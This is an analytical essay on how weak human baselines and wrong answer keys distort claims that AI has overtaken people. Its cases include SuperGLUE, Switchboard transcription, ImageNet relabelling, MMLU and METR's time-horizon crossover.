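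Rare outcomes remain hard to judge even after this much driving. The Waymo cars in the study had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate, 50 million miles would produce only about one. A driver no safer than average would therefore have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

All these comparisons are with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues note that such comparisons don't show how a car compares with how well a person could drive, and that a lower crash rate than people's doesn't by itself make a car safe. Waymo has also tested its system against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

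## The case that human baselines are too weak to date a crossover

A crossover date depends on both the AI's score and the human score, so an error in the human score makes the date wrong. Researchers usually measure the human score much less carefully than the AI's. Waymo, for example, can't say when its cars became safer than sober, attentive drivers without a crash rate for those drivers, and many claims that AI has overtaken people have a similar gap.

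People who take this view argue that a human score depends on who took the test, what they were paid, how long they had, what they could see, and whether researchers counted one person's answers or a vote among five. Chess mostly avoided this problem in 1997 because the computer had to beat one named person, the world champion. Many AI benchmarks instead use the average score of a few people who signed up online. Someone can accept this argument and still think that AI has improved, or even that it is now ahead.

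### Language tests in 2023

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language tasks, was a standard test of whether a program could understand text. By 2023 the best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks, and people ranked eighth on the overall leaderboard. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of reading comprehension, people ranked 30th. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced where such human scores came from and concluded that the claims of superhuman performance had no sound basis. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

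On almost every SuperGLUE task, people answered only a sample of the questions used to test the AI systems. For BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the test. People scored 89% and the best system scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance.

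The organisers also combined people's answers differently across tasks. They took a majority vote on most tasks, but on one about word meanings they averaged individual scores, which gave 80%. The choice can make a large difference. In the earlier example, voting raised five people's score from 80% to 94%.

Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and for some tasks it wasn't reported. Workers on the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the scores, though they didn't test this. Doubts have also come up about whether participants had enough reason to try on the long tasks that the AI evaluator METR gives to people.

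Some questions also had faulty answers. One asked what causes changes in an object's motion, and the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. A careful reader could easily lose a mark on such a question, while a system trained on thousands of examples from the same source may pick up the patterns behind the answer key. Declerck and colleagues cite one question-answering system whose accuracy fell from 76% to below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data.

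Some of these flaws favoured the humans. Voting tends to raise the human score, and for six of the tasks the organisers admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round. Those baselines may overstate how well an ordinary reader would do, even if a careful reader could beat them.

Declerck and colleagues also admit that they hadn't shown that people were still better than the systems. They write that nobody could claim this without results from fair tests. It was reasonable to leave the question open in 2023.

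Part of this argument is now weaker. The systems that beat people then were specialized models, trained on examples from each benchmark. ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, scored only 58% on a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects on which people scored 100%. General-purpose models now outscore people who answered the same questions, as 12 of 18 did in Kelly and colleagues' test, so their lead is harder to attribute to the quirks of one benchmark. But many benchmarks still have a poor human baseline or none.

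### What people could see

Kang and colleagues audited 101 image-benchmark papers and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but the papers don't give enough detail for anyone to repeat them.

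Kang and colleagues then measured how much the missing details matter. They took 960 questions about pictures, 96 from each of ten benchmark sets, and cut each question to two options, one right and one wrong. Each picture either appeared for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for the eyes to move, or stayed until the person moved on. The question came either before the picture or only after it. A smaller study used 192 of the questions with their original two to five options. In total, 153 people gave 35,136 answers.

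| What people saw | All 960 questions, two options | 192 questions, two options | The same 192, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief picture, then question | 66.9% | 59.2% | 41.1% |
| Question, then brief picture | 68.7% | 62.3% | 41.5% |
| Picture at own pace, then question | 75.8% | 67.2% | 51.0% |
| Question, then picture at own pace | 81.0% | 73.6% | 57.8% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored people who had only a glimpse before they saw the question, but only 6 outscored people who read the question first and took their time. On one benchmark of everyday scenes, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points.

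The drop from 13 models to 6 overstates the problem, because a glimpse is not a fair test of what people can see. Most of the stronger models receive the question together with the picture, so the last row of the table is the natural comparison, and Kang and colleagues recommend it as the standard. Showing people the question too late is a more realistic mistake, and it lowered their scores by 5 points when they had unlimited time. The number of options mattered more. People scored 16 to 21 points lower with the original options, so a human score from a two-option test is not a valid baseline for a model that has to choose from five.

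Three of the ten benchmark sets already had a single published human score, and people in the new experiment came close to only one of those scores. On Winoground, which tests whether a caption matches a picture, the published score was 89.5%, and people in the experiment scored 87.5% in the best condition. On MMVP, another test of visual detail, the scores were 95.7% and 82.5%, even though the published score used a stricter rule that gave credit only when both questions in a pair were right. The largest gap was on V*, a test of small details in large photographs, where the published score was 98.95% and people in the experiment scored 60.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. These comparisons are rough because the published scores cover each full benchmark in its original format.

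The new V* score is probably the worse guide to what people can do. Participants saw each picture at most 6.7 inches wide and couldn't zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. Someone doing this task at work would enlarge the picture.

This handicap explains only part of the models' lead. Using the published human scores on all three benchmarks instead of the new ones would raise the human average in the best condition from 81% to about 86%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, scored about 88%. People might gain a few more points if they could zoom in on the other benchmarks that depend on fine detail. A better baseline would probably reduce the number of models ahead of people, but the best model has a comfortable margin.

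### The dispute over telephone speech

Speech researchers had a public argument about human baselines a decade ago. The test came from a set of recorded American phone calls that NIST put together in 2000. One half, Switchboard, has strangers discussing a set topic. The other half, CallHome, has friends and relatives talking about whatever they like. Researchers compare a transcript with a reference transcript and calculate

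word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words in the reference

For years, speech recognition researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on conversational speech. The figure came from an older paper that credited it to a "personal communication" and gave no data.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the human error rate in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Their employer, Microsoft, sent audio to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week they included the test recordings without saying so. As usual, one person transcribed the audio and a second listened again and corrected the text. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than this process on both halves of the test, and the team declared human parity.

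Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM thought the human error rate looked high, so they ran their own test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). Three transcribers with good records studied the conventions behind the reference transcripts and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. A fourth, more senior transcriber then checked their work.

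| | Switchboard errors | CallHome errors |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best human transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that AI had not yet reached parity on Switchboard and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream".

Both Switchboard claims rest on weak evidence. The Switchboard half of the test has about 21,400 words, so Microsoft's lead of 0.1 points came to around 20 words. IBM's 5.1% is the error rate of the best of three transcribers, and IBM chose that person by their score on the test itself. The three averaged 5.7% before the senior transcriber checked their work, slightly worse than IBM's system, and 5.3% afterward, slightly better. By that average, whether IBM's system had reached human parity depended on whether a second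 person had checked the human transcripts.

IBM's choice of transcriber didn't matter on CallHome, because even the worst of the three, before any checking, had an error rate of 8.7%, well below the system's 10.3%. Microsoft's claim of parity on that test depended entirely on its weak human score.

Two members of the Microsoft team, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), later replied in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They agreed that IBM had made a more thorough effort to find the limits of human accuracy. Microsoft had wanted to know how well professionals do in their everyday work. Its transcribers also heard the calls as separate snippets, while IBM's could listen to the whole conversation. Hearing the whole conversation would help most on CallHome, where relatives mention people and events a stranger wouldn't know.

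Stolcke and Droppo called human accuracy a "moving target", since more transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would make even fewer errors. They asked how much human effort to allow but didn't propose an answer. The answer depends partly on which people should count, which measurement can't settle.

Saon and colleagues had warned that 36 of the 40 Switchboard speakers also appeared in the data used to train the systems. Microsoft's system did have a higher error rate on the four new speakers, at 7.5% compared with 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had no such training, did worse on the same four by almost exactly as much, so those speakers were probably harder to follow.

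### What corrected transcripts changed

On Switchboard, the reference transcripts mattered more than the choice of transcribers. A linguist corrected the references for *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022). Most of the changes undid an automatic step that had split every contraction into separate words, such as "I'm" into "I am". Researchers have also found errors in the labels of well-known image collections.

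With the corrections and some changes to the scoring, the error rate of IBM's best later system fell from a published 4.3% to 2.3%, so nearly half of its apparent errors had come from the test. A lead of 0.1 points, like Microsoft's in 2016, is too small to show that a system has passed humans when faults in the scoring can change the error rate by 2 points.

Faria and colleagues also bought four transcripts from human transcription services and scored them in the same way. The best two had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. The other two had rates of about 12% and 13%, mostly because they left words out. The linguist could consult all four while correcting the references, which if anything favored the human transcripts. IBM's research system still made about half as many errors as the best human transcript. The system also had advantages, since most of the speakers were in its training data and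 its developers had tuned it on the test.

By early 2022, the best research system was clearly more accurate than professional transcribers on Switchboard. Under the old scoring, it had also beaten IBM's stricter estimate of human error, 5.1%. Commercial services were about as accurate as people. Microsoft's had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about 3 cents a minute, while the two best human services charged $1.25 and $2.75 a minute.

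Even then, the result for those commercial services depended on the measure. Both of the better human services beat every commercial AI service when the score ignored missing words and counted only the share of transcribed words that were right. Human transcribers often leave out a stutter or a repeated "I", which the standard measure counts as an error even though most readers would prefer it. The research system was ahead on both measures. Faria and colleagues didn't test CallHome, where the human lead had been much larger.

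### Baselines that nobody measured

Like the 4% figure for phone calls, some other human baselines were never properly measured. The best known is probably the 89.8% often given as expert performance on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created MMLU, estimated this figure rather than testing a group of experts. They used 95th-percentile scores from the real exams that some of the questions came from, and made an educated guess for subjects without such data.

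The result describes a hypothetical team with a top candidate in each of 57 subjects. The people Hendrycks and colleagues tested were crowdworkers with no special training, who scored 34.5% on questions where guessing earns 25%.

These two baselines give very different dates. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020, so AI was ahead of the crowdworkers from the start. In December 2023 Google announced that its Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts on MMLU with a score of 90.0%, which was 0.2 points above a baseline that was partly a guess.

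Without a human baseline, AI can also look further behind humans than anyone has shown. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,490 computer-based tasks from more than 250 experts across 55 fields, including law, radiology and animation. The best AI agent in June 2026 fully completed 24% of the public tasks, and no agent completed more than one of the 38 hardest.

The College Fix, a news site, quoted the Berkeley centre behind the test as saying that agents were "still far from human-level performance" on the hardest tasks. Snorkel AI, a company that supported the test, describes the results on its web page *Agents’ Last Exam* as "a reality check" on forecasts that agents will soon outperform people at almost all jobs. But Sun and colleagues tested only agents and report no human score.

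The tasks come from projects that experts had already finished, which shows that at least one person could do each of them but not that the human score would be 100%. The experts had taken days or weeks, whereas the agents had five hours, although fewer than 4% of their runs reached that limit. A second expert would also have to pass checks based on someone else's finished work. One task is to choose between two readers' markings on each of nine chest X-rays, and full marks require matching a hidden answer key. Another is to produce the full score of an orchestral recording, and a submission with a missing screenshot gets zero. People's scores could vary as widely as they did on Mercor's accounting tasks, where the experts who checked the answer key did far better than Barton's participants.

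Even so, the Berkeley claim is probably right about the hardest tasks. Agents complete at most one in 38 of them, so they could match experts only if experts also failed nearly all of this work, which is hard to believe because people in their own field have done it. But the test can't show how far behind the agents are, or what score they would need to catch up.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that judged the models by the standard it applies to its own staff. None of the models met that standard. This is more informative than having no human comparison, but employees may not always meet their employer's standard either.

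### How far a weak baseline moves the date

If AI is improving quickly, a large error in the human score may move the crossover by only a few months. This is a good reply to much of the argument, and it is possible to check roughly how far it goes. Suppose that the odds of success double every d months, as on the invented curve used earlier. Replacing a human score of h₁ with h₂ then moves the crossover by

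d × log₂ [ (h₂ / (1 − h₂)) ÷ (h₁ / (1 − h₁)) ]

months. The table uses two doubling times: the six months of the invented example, and the 15 months implied by Ho and colleagues' data for a benchmark with a slope of 1. For multiple-choice questions, the calculation first rescales the scores so that pure guessing counts as zero.

| Change in the human baseline | Shift if odds double every 6 months | Shift if odds double every 15 months |
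|---|---|---|
| Picture questions: question shown after the picture, then before it (75.8% to 81.0%) | 4 months | 9 months |
| Picture questions: brief glimpse, then question first and no time limit (66.9% to 81.0%) | 10 months | 25 months |
| MMLU: crowdworkers, then estimated experts (34.5% to 89.8%) | 33 months | 82 months |
| Accounting: study participants, then quality-control experts (37% to 99%) | 44 months | 111 months |

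The reply works well for the first row, where a sensible researcher might use either method. It works badly for the last two rows, where the baselines come from very different groups of people or from people doing very different jobs. The figures are rough, and real progress can be faster, as it was on Barton's simplified accounting tasks. On MMLU, more than three years passed between GPT-3 and Google's announcement.

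Switchboard falls in between. The crossover came in 2016 by Microsoft's human score, and no later than early 2022 by IBM's stricter one. The actual gap between the two crossovers was probably much shorter than those dates suggest, because IBM's system was only 0.4 points short of the stricter score in 2017 and error rates had been falling fast.

An error in the baseline also matters more when people are nearly perfect. If an AI's odds of answering correctly double every six months, raising the human score from 50% to 53% delays the crossover by about one month, while raising it from 95% to 98% delays it by about eight. The tasks people find easiest therefore need the most careful baselines, and testing a handful of volunteers on 100 questions is not enough to tell 95% from 98%.

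A weak baseline matters less for judging who is ahead today than for dating a crossover. People's lead on Humanity's Sixth Sense and Waymo's lead over human drivers are both too large for any plausible correction to the baseline to reverse.

A weak human baseline is a serious problem for measuring how long AI takes to get from human level to near-perfection, because any error in the crossover date changes the length of that period. The eighteen-month period in Barton's study, for example, starts when AI matched the participants' average. If the right human score were the quality-control experts' 99% instead, the period would have been close to zero.

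## Wrong answer keys and the highest score anyone can reach

If people score 91% on a test, the missing nine points may be their mistakes or mistakes in the answer key. If the mistakes are theirs, AI can surpass people and still have plenty of room to improve, but if the mistakes are in the key, a system that matches people is already close to the best possible score. On the Switchboard phone calls, for example, nearly half of the apparent errors of IBM's best system came from the test.

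Let e be the share of questions with a wrong label. A faultless performer is marked wrong on exactly those questions, so the ceiling on its score is about 1 − e, or 95% if 5% of labels are wrong. The ceiling is lower if some questions have several right answers and the key accepts only one, because even a faultless performer has to guess which one.

### How the less accurate performer can score higher

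Wrong labels can favour AI over people if the AI has learned to repeat them. Take a test of two-choice questions with 5% wrong labels, and a person who is truly right 96% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to the labels. The person earns a mark for a right answer to a correctly labelled question or a wrong answer to a wrongly labelled one:

0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.914

Now take an AI model that is truly right only 94% of the time but has learned half of the label mistakes from similar questions in its training data. It gives the wrong answer that the key rewards on 2.5% of the questions. Its other mistakes, 3.5% of the total, fall on correctly labelled questions:

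(0.95 − 0.035) + 0.025 = 0.94

The model scores 94% and the person 91.4%, although the person is right more often. The model also seems to be one point short of the ceiling, but it fails 6% of the time.

More generally, a performer with true accuracy a who repeats a share k of the wrong labels gets

score = a − e(1 − 2k)

If the person and the model matched wrong labels only by accident, the more accurate one would still score higher and the measured crossover date would be right. A model that has learned some of the wrong labels appears to cross over too early. If it had learned half of them, it would match the person's score of 91.4% when its true accuracy was also 91.4%. On the invented curve used earlier, where the odds of success double every six months, that is about seven months before its true accuracy reaches the person's 96%.

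Deleting the mislabelled questions would still leave the model narrowly ahead, because it gets 96.3% of the correctly labelled questions right and the person gets 96%. To see the true order, someone has to correct the labels and mark the answers again.

### The people behind ImageNet's human score

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. The task was to name the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed. The 5.1% figure comes from one person, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more. A second person practised on only 100, labelled 258 and missed 12.0%. GoogLeNet, the program that won the 2014 competition, missed 6.8% of the 1,500 pictures the first person labelled.

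On the 204 pictures that both people labelled, at least one of them was right on all but five. This combined error rate of 2.4% was much lower than either person's alone and about half of GoogLeNet's. The scoring is generous to people, since the pair had up to ten guesses between them, but the result shows how much the human level depended on one person's preparation.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result below the human rate of 5.1%. The paper cautioned that this didn't show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. The lead was only 0.16 points, and the human rate, measured on 1,500 pictures, has a margin of error of about 1.1 points.

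Russakovsky and colleagues judged that about five of the 1,500 pictures had a wrong label, which would put the ceiling at 99.7% and mean that nearly all of the 5.1% human error rate came from real mistakes. But they found these wrong labels while inspecting the mistakes of the person and the program, so they would have missed any that both had matched. Allowing five guesses per picture also makes it easier to match a wrong label, because the person or program can offer it alongside the right one.

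### What better labels changed

ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a category, then asked people whether each picture showed it. Someone asked about a "quill" might say yes without knowing that "feather boa" was another possible category. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues showed people up to eight candidate labels at once and let them accept more than one.

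They then scored the original labels against the new ones, and the original labels got 90.0%. Two AI models scored slightly higher, so they were better than the original labels at naming what people saw in the pictures. The better of the two had scored 88.4% by the original labels. That was within two points of the most a faultless performer could have scored, although the model had seemed to have more than 11 points left to gain.

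Beyer and colleagues also found that the best models had learned which label the answer key tends to give when several are correct. For example, a photograph labelled "desktop computer" usually also shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Someone who picked one of the correct labels at random would match the key on about 30% of these pictures, but two of the top models matched it on 71%.

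Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 supposed mistakes that a leading model made on 20,000 pictures, under a scoring rule that accepted any correct label. They found that 298 were correct or unclear, or came from a faulty label. The review raised the model's score from 96.3% to 97.9%, closing almost half of the gap to 100%.

| Labels and scoring | Best AI model | Best person | Ceiling |
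|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, five guesses, 2015 | 95.1% | 94.9% | about 99.7%, by the estimate of the time |
| Original labels, one guess, 2020 | 88.4% | not tested | at most about 90% |
| Reassessed labels, one guess, 2020 | 90.6% | not tested | 100% if the new labels are right |
| Any correct label accepted, one guess, 2022 | 98.6% | 97.4% | 100% if the new labels are right |

The last row covers 1,000 pictures that both AI and people had labelled. The best model's lead came entirely from animals and other organisms, where it scored 98.4% and the person scored 95.4%. On objects, the person was slightly ahead, by 99.0% to 98.8%.

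Vasudevan and colleagues also found that about 40% of the first model's remaining mistakes were ones most people would find obviously wrong, such as calling a piece of dough a jigsaw puzzle. They reviewed only answers marked wrong, so any wrong label that a model had matched stayed in the key. Their review could therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

A newer relabelling suggests that such matches are common. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1 points from the correction, while EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained only 0.05.

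| | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the original labels | 91.3% | 72.5% |
| Score by the corrected labels | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| Right where the original label was correct | 97% | 81% |
| Right where the original label was wrong | 34% | 44% |

EVA-02 was far more accurate than GPT-5.4 overall but did worse on the mislabelled pictures. It gained credit for the 34% of those pictures that it got right, so its score could stay level only if it lost about as much credit elsewhere. This implies that it had repeated at least a third of the wrong labels, which makes the invented model that learned half of them plausible.

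As AI improves, wrong labels also make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 61% of the 1,892 ImageNet pictures that 66 models all got wrong were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object that every model had truly missed.

Anyone who builds a hard test by collecting questions that AI fails runs this risk. ImageNet-Hard is one such test, and 32% of the pictures it took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Careful selection can avoid the problem. For ImageNet-A, another such test, people picked out clear pictures from those the AI had failed, and Guo's audit put its share of wrong labels at about 10%, no worse than ImageNet's.

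### Cleaned benchmarks and recent audits

Language benchmarks also contain wrong answers in their keys. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, took questions from 15 older benchmarks that many researchers regarded as finished, because scores had levelled off and the remaining errors looked like noise. They inspected every question that at least one of several models got wrong, then corrected wrong labels and removed flawed questions. They called the revised versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning a perfect score should be possible.

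Faulty questions or labels caused most of the models' errors on eight of the 14 benchmarks that allowed a comparison, and real failures caused most of them on the other six, so neither side of the dispute was right about every benchmark. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, cleaning cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. On high-school maths questions from MMLU, faulty questions or labels caused only 5% of the errors.

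Some of the real failures were on very easy questions. In one, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", and most of the models failed to identify "it" as the coffee. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones probably do better. But a developer who had dismissed the remaining errors as noise would have missed these failures.

A system can even score well above one that gives only correct answers. RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which AI systems sort into 16 types such as letters, memos and invoices. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, including some on pages that fit more than one type. A system can score 98.8% on this test only by matching nearly nine in ten of the wrong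 labels.

That is possible because the mistakes follow patterns. Of the "letters" that Larson and Leach relabeled, 84% were really memos, so a system can learn to call that kind of memo a letter. About 35% of the test pages also have a copy or near-copy in the training data. With these and other faults removed, the best model they retrained was right 96.5% of the time. They didn't retest the system with the reported score of 98.8%, but an error rate of a few percent is easier to believe than 1.2%.

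Language models may learn wrong labels too. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) tested reward models, which are programs that rate other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar programs. The leading model may have seen the test questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the test.

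In physics, by contrast, faulty tests made AI look much worse than it was. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six benchmarks. One of these, CMT-Benchmark, has 50 questions about condensed matter theory. After the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87%. Errors in the test had caused about two-thirds of the gap between the model's original score and 100%. On another benchmark, the automatic marker gave no credit for a correct formula because the model had written it in a different but equivalent form.

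The same model's rise from 47% to 79% on HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, is weaker evidence. The physicists checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, and the test shrank from 202 questions to 116. Deleting 86 questions on which a model scored nothing would by itself raise 47% to 82%. Deleting questions that are really flawed is fair, but any flawed question on which the model happened to match the key stayed in. To find out whether AI has passed physicists, someone would also have to mark physicists' answers with the corrected key.

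### When people disagree with the key

Some questions have no true answer to check the key against. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked 117 people to judge items from nine benchmarks, most of them about morals, humour or social situations. On average, people agreed with the key 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark is supportive, they agreed only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The key marks the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average.

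A human score of 70% on such a test doesn't mean people fail 30% of the time. A system that scored 90% would be better than people at predicting the key, but that is a poor reason to say it had surpassed them at judging support. But Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that are largely matters of opinion, so their result is weak evidence about the answer keys in maths or accounting.

### Why 99% is so hard to measure

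A test needs a more accurate answer key as the systems it measures get closer to perfection. METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a fixed success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human needs to do the task. METR estimates that measuring the horizon for 99% success would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with label error far below 1%.

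A system that succeeds 99% of the time fails about three of 300 tasks. If 1% of the tasks are broken or mislabelled, a faultless system also appears to fail about three, so the two get about the same score. If faulty tasks limit every system's score to 98%, the estimated 99% horizon will be zero even for a faultless system.

The tasks have to be diverse because a set of similar ones may leave out the kind the system fails. This diversity makes the test expensive. METR's original study had only about 170 tasks, ranging in length from seconds to hours. If each task takes a person eight hours, a single human attempt at each of 300 tasks would take 2,400 hours. Testing for a target of 99.9% would require about ten times as many tasks and a tenth of the label error.

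Even careful reviewers may not be accurate enough. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their labels for 100 maths questions with another team's, they differed on one, because an expert on the other team had changed a right answer to a wrong one. One mistake in 100 is too many for a 99% test. Programs can generate puzzles whose answer keys have far fewer mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues found no bad questions in two sets of 200 such puzzles, but puzzles made from a template are seldom diverse.

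### How to settle the question for a given test

Wrong labels on a share e of the questions can change anyone's score by at most e, so they can't reverse a lead of more than 2e on the same questions. People's 38-point lead on Humanity's Sixth Sense would hold even if 18% of its labels were wrong. AI's first lead on ImageNet was only 0.16 points, so wrong labels on just 0.3% of the questions might have reversed it.

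When the lead is smaller than 2e, someone has to audit the key. Experts who haven't seen the key or the AI's answers should answer a random sample of the questions, including ones that AI and people got right. About 450 questions are enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points. The experts should then discuss each disagreement with the key, correct any errors in it, and mark the human and AI answers again. They should also report how often people and AI gave the same wrong answers as the key, because this can reverse their order.

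Even a rough audit can rule out label error as the main reason for a low score. *TamilEOT* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model can tell if a Tamil speaker on the phone has finished talking. Based on one listener's check of 197 clips, the highest reachable score is about 97%. The best model scores 86%, so it must lose most of the other 14 points through its own mistakes.

Other tests may never give a firm answer. Guo found that the relabellings by Beyer's and Volkov's teams agree on whether an original ImageNet label is right for only 86% of the pictures. If careful reviewers disagree about one picture in seven, a third relabelling is unlikely to settle whether a system that scores 97% is really better than a person who scores 96%. Researchers can still report the comparison under both sets of labels, but they shouldn't announce a crossover if the order changes from one set to the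 other.

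## Where human and AI success rates cross as tasks get longer

People and AI both fail more often as tasks get longer, but their success rates fall at different speeds. An AI system may be better than people at ten-minute tasks and worse at ten-hour ones. In that case, the crossover is the task length at which their success rates are equal. The best data come from METR, which has given software tasks of very different lengths to both professionals and AI models.

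### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. For example, spotting the shell script among four file names takes about three seconds, and making a trading program run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

The researchers first timed professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needed one hour and another needed four, the task counts as two hours long. They had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

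Each AI model then made about eight attempts at each task, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Ho and colleagues' equation. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

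GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, measured by how long tasks take a person. AI usually finishes them much faster. The horizon marks an even chance of success overall, but results varied from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

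Dropping the failed attempts matters a lot because people often failed at the longer tasks. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at those, compared with 236 of 249 at the shortest tasks, which take under a minute. Kwa and colleagues kept only the successes partly because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or a lack of expertise. They acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out people who would have needed longer.

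ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47% but barely changes how fast they grow. If this adjustment lengthened every task by the same proportion, the human and AI curves would move together, so it wouldn't change who is ahead.

### Why 50% is not a human level

METR's human participants often failed at two-hour tasks too, so a two-hour AI horizon is not simply the ability to do whatever a person can do in two hours. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same method to people, the human horizon was only about 1.5 hours, although they paid participants to spend up to eight hours on a task.

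A more exact figure for the human horizon is 98 minutes. On the same curve, the human 80% horizon is about eight minutes, and human success on 16-hour tasks is 22%. An AI system that has to succeed at half of 16-hour tasks therefore needs more than twice the success rate of these people.

If a 50% success rate were the right test, AI would have passed METR's participants in spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 reached a time horizon of about 110 minutes. The lead was small compared with METR's usual margin of error, a factor of about two in each direction.

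For other work, a 50% success rate is far too low. METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, and few people would hire someone who failed to make coffee half the time. A fixed success rate can therefore be too strict for hard tasks and too lenient for easy ones.

### Finding the task length where the curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, proposes comparing AI with people's actual success rate at each length. Its human-relative horizon is the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. Both curves have the form

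logit p = α + β log₂ t

where t is in minutes and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. α sets the success rate on a one-minute task, and β is how much the logit changes each time the length doubles. β is negative here because longer tasks are harder.

At the crossing, people and AI have the same chance of success:

α_human + β_human log₂ t = α_AI + β_AI log₂ t

Collecting the terms with log₂ t gives

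log₂ t = (α_human − α_AI) ÷ (β_AI − β_human)

The post gives α = 2.55 and β = −0.39 for METR's participants, and α = 4.1 and β = −0.58 for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore does better on short tasks, but its odds of success fall faster as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length cuts its odds by about 44%, compared with about a third for people. With these rounded numbers, the curves cross at about 286 minutes (2^8.16). The unrounded numbers give 269 minutes, or about 4.5 hours.

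| Task length | METR's participants | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

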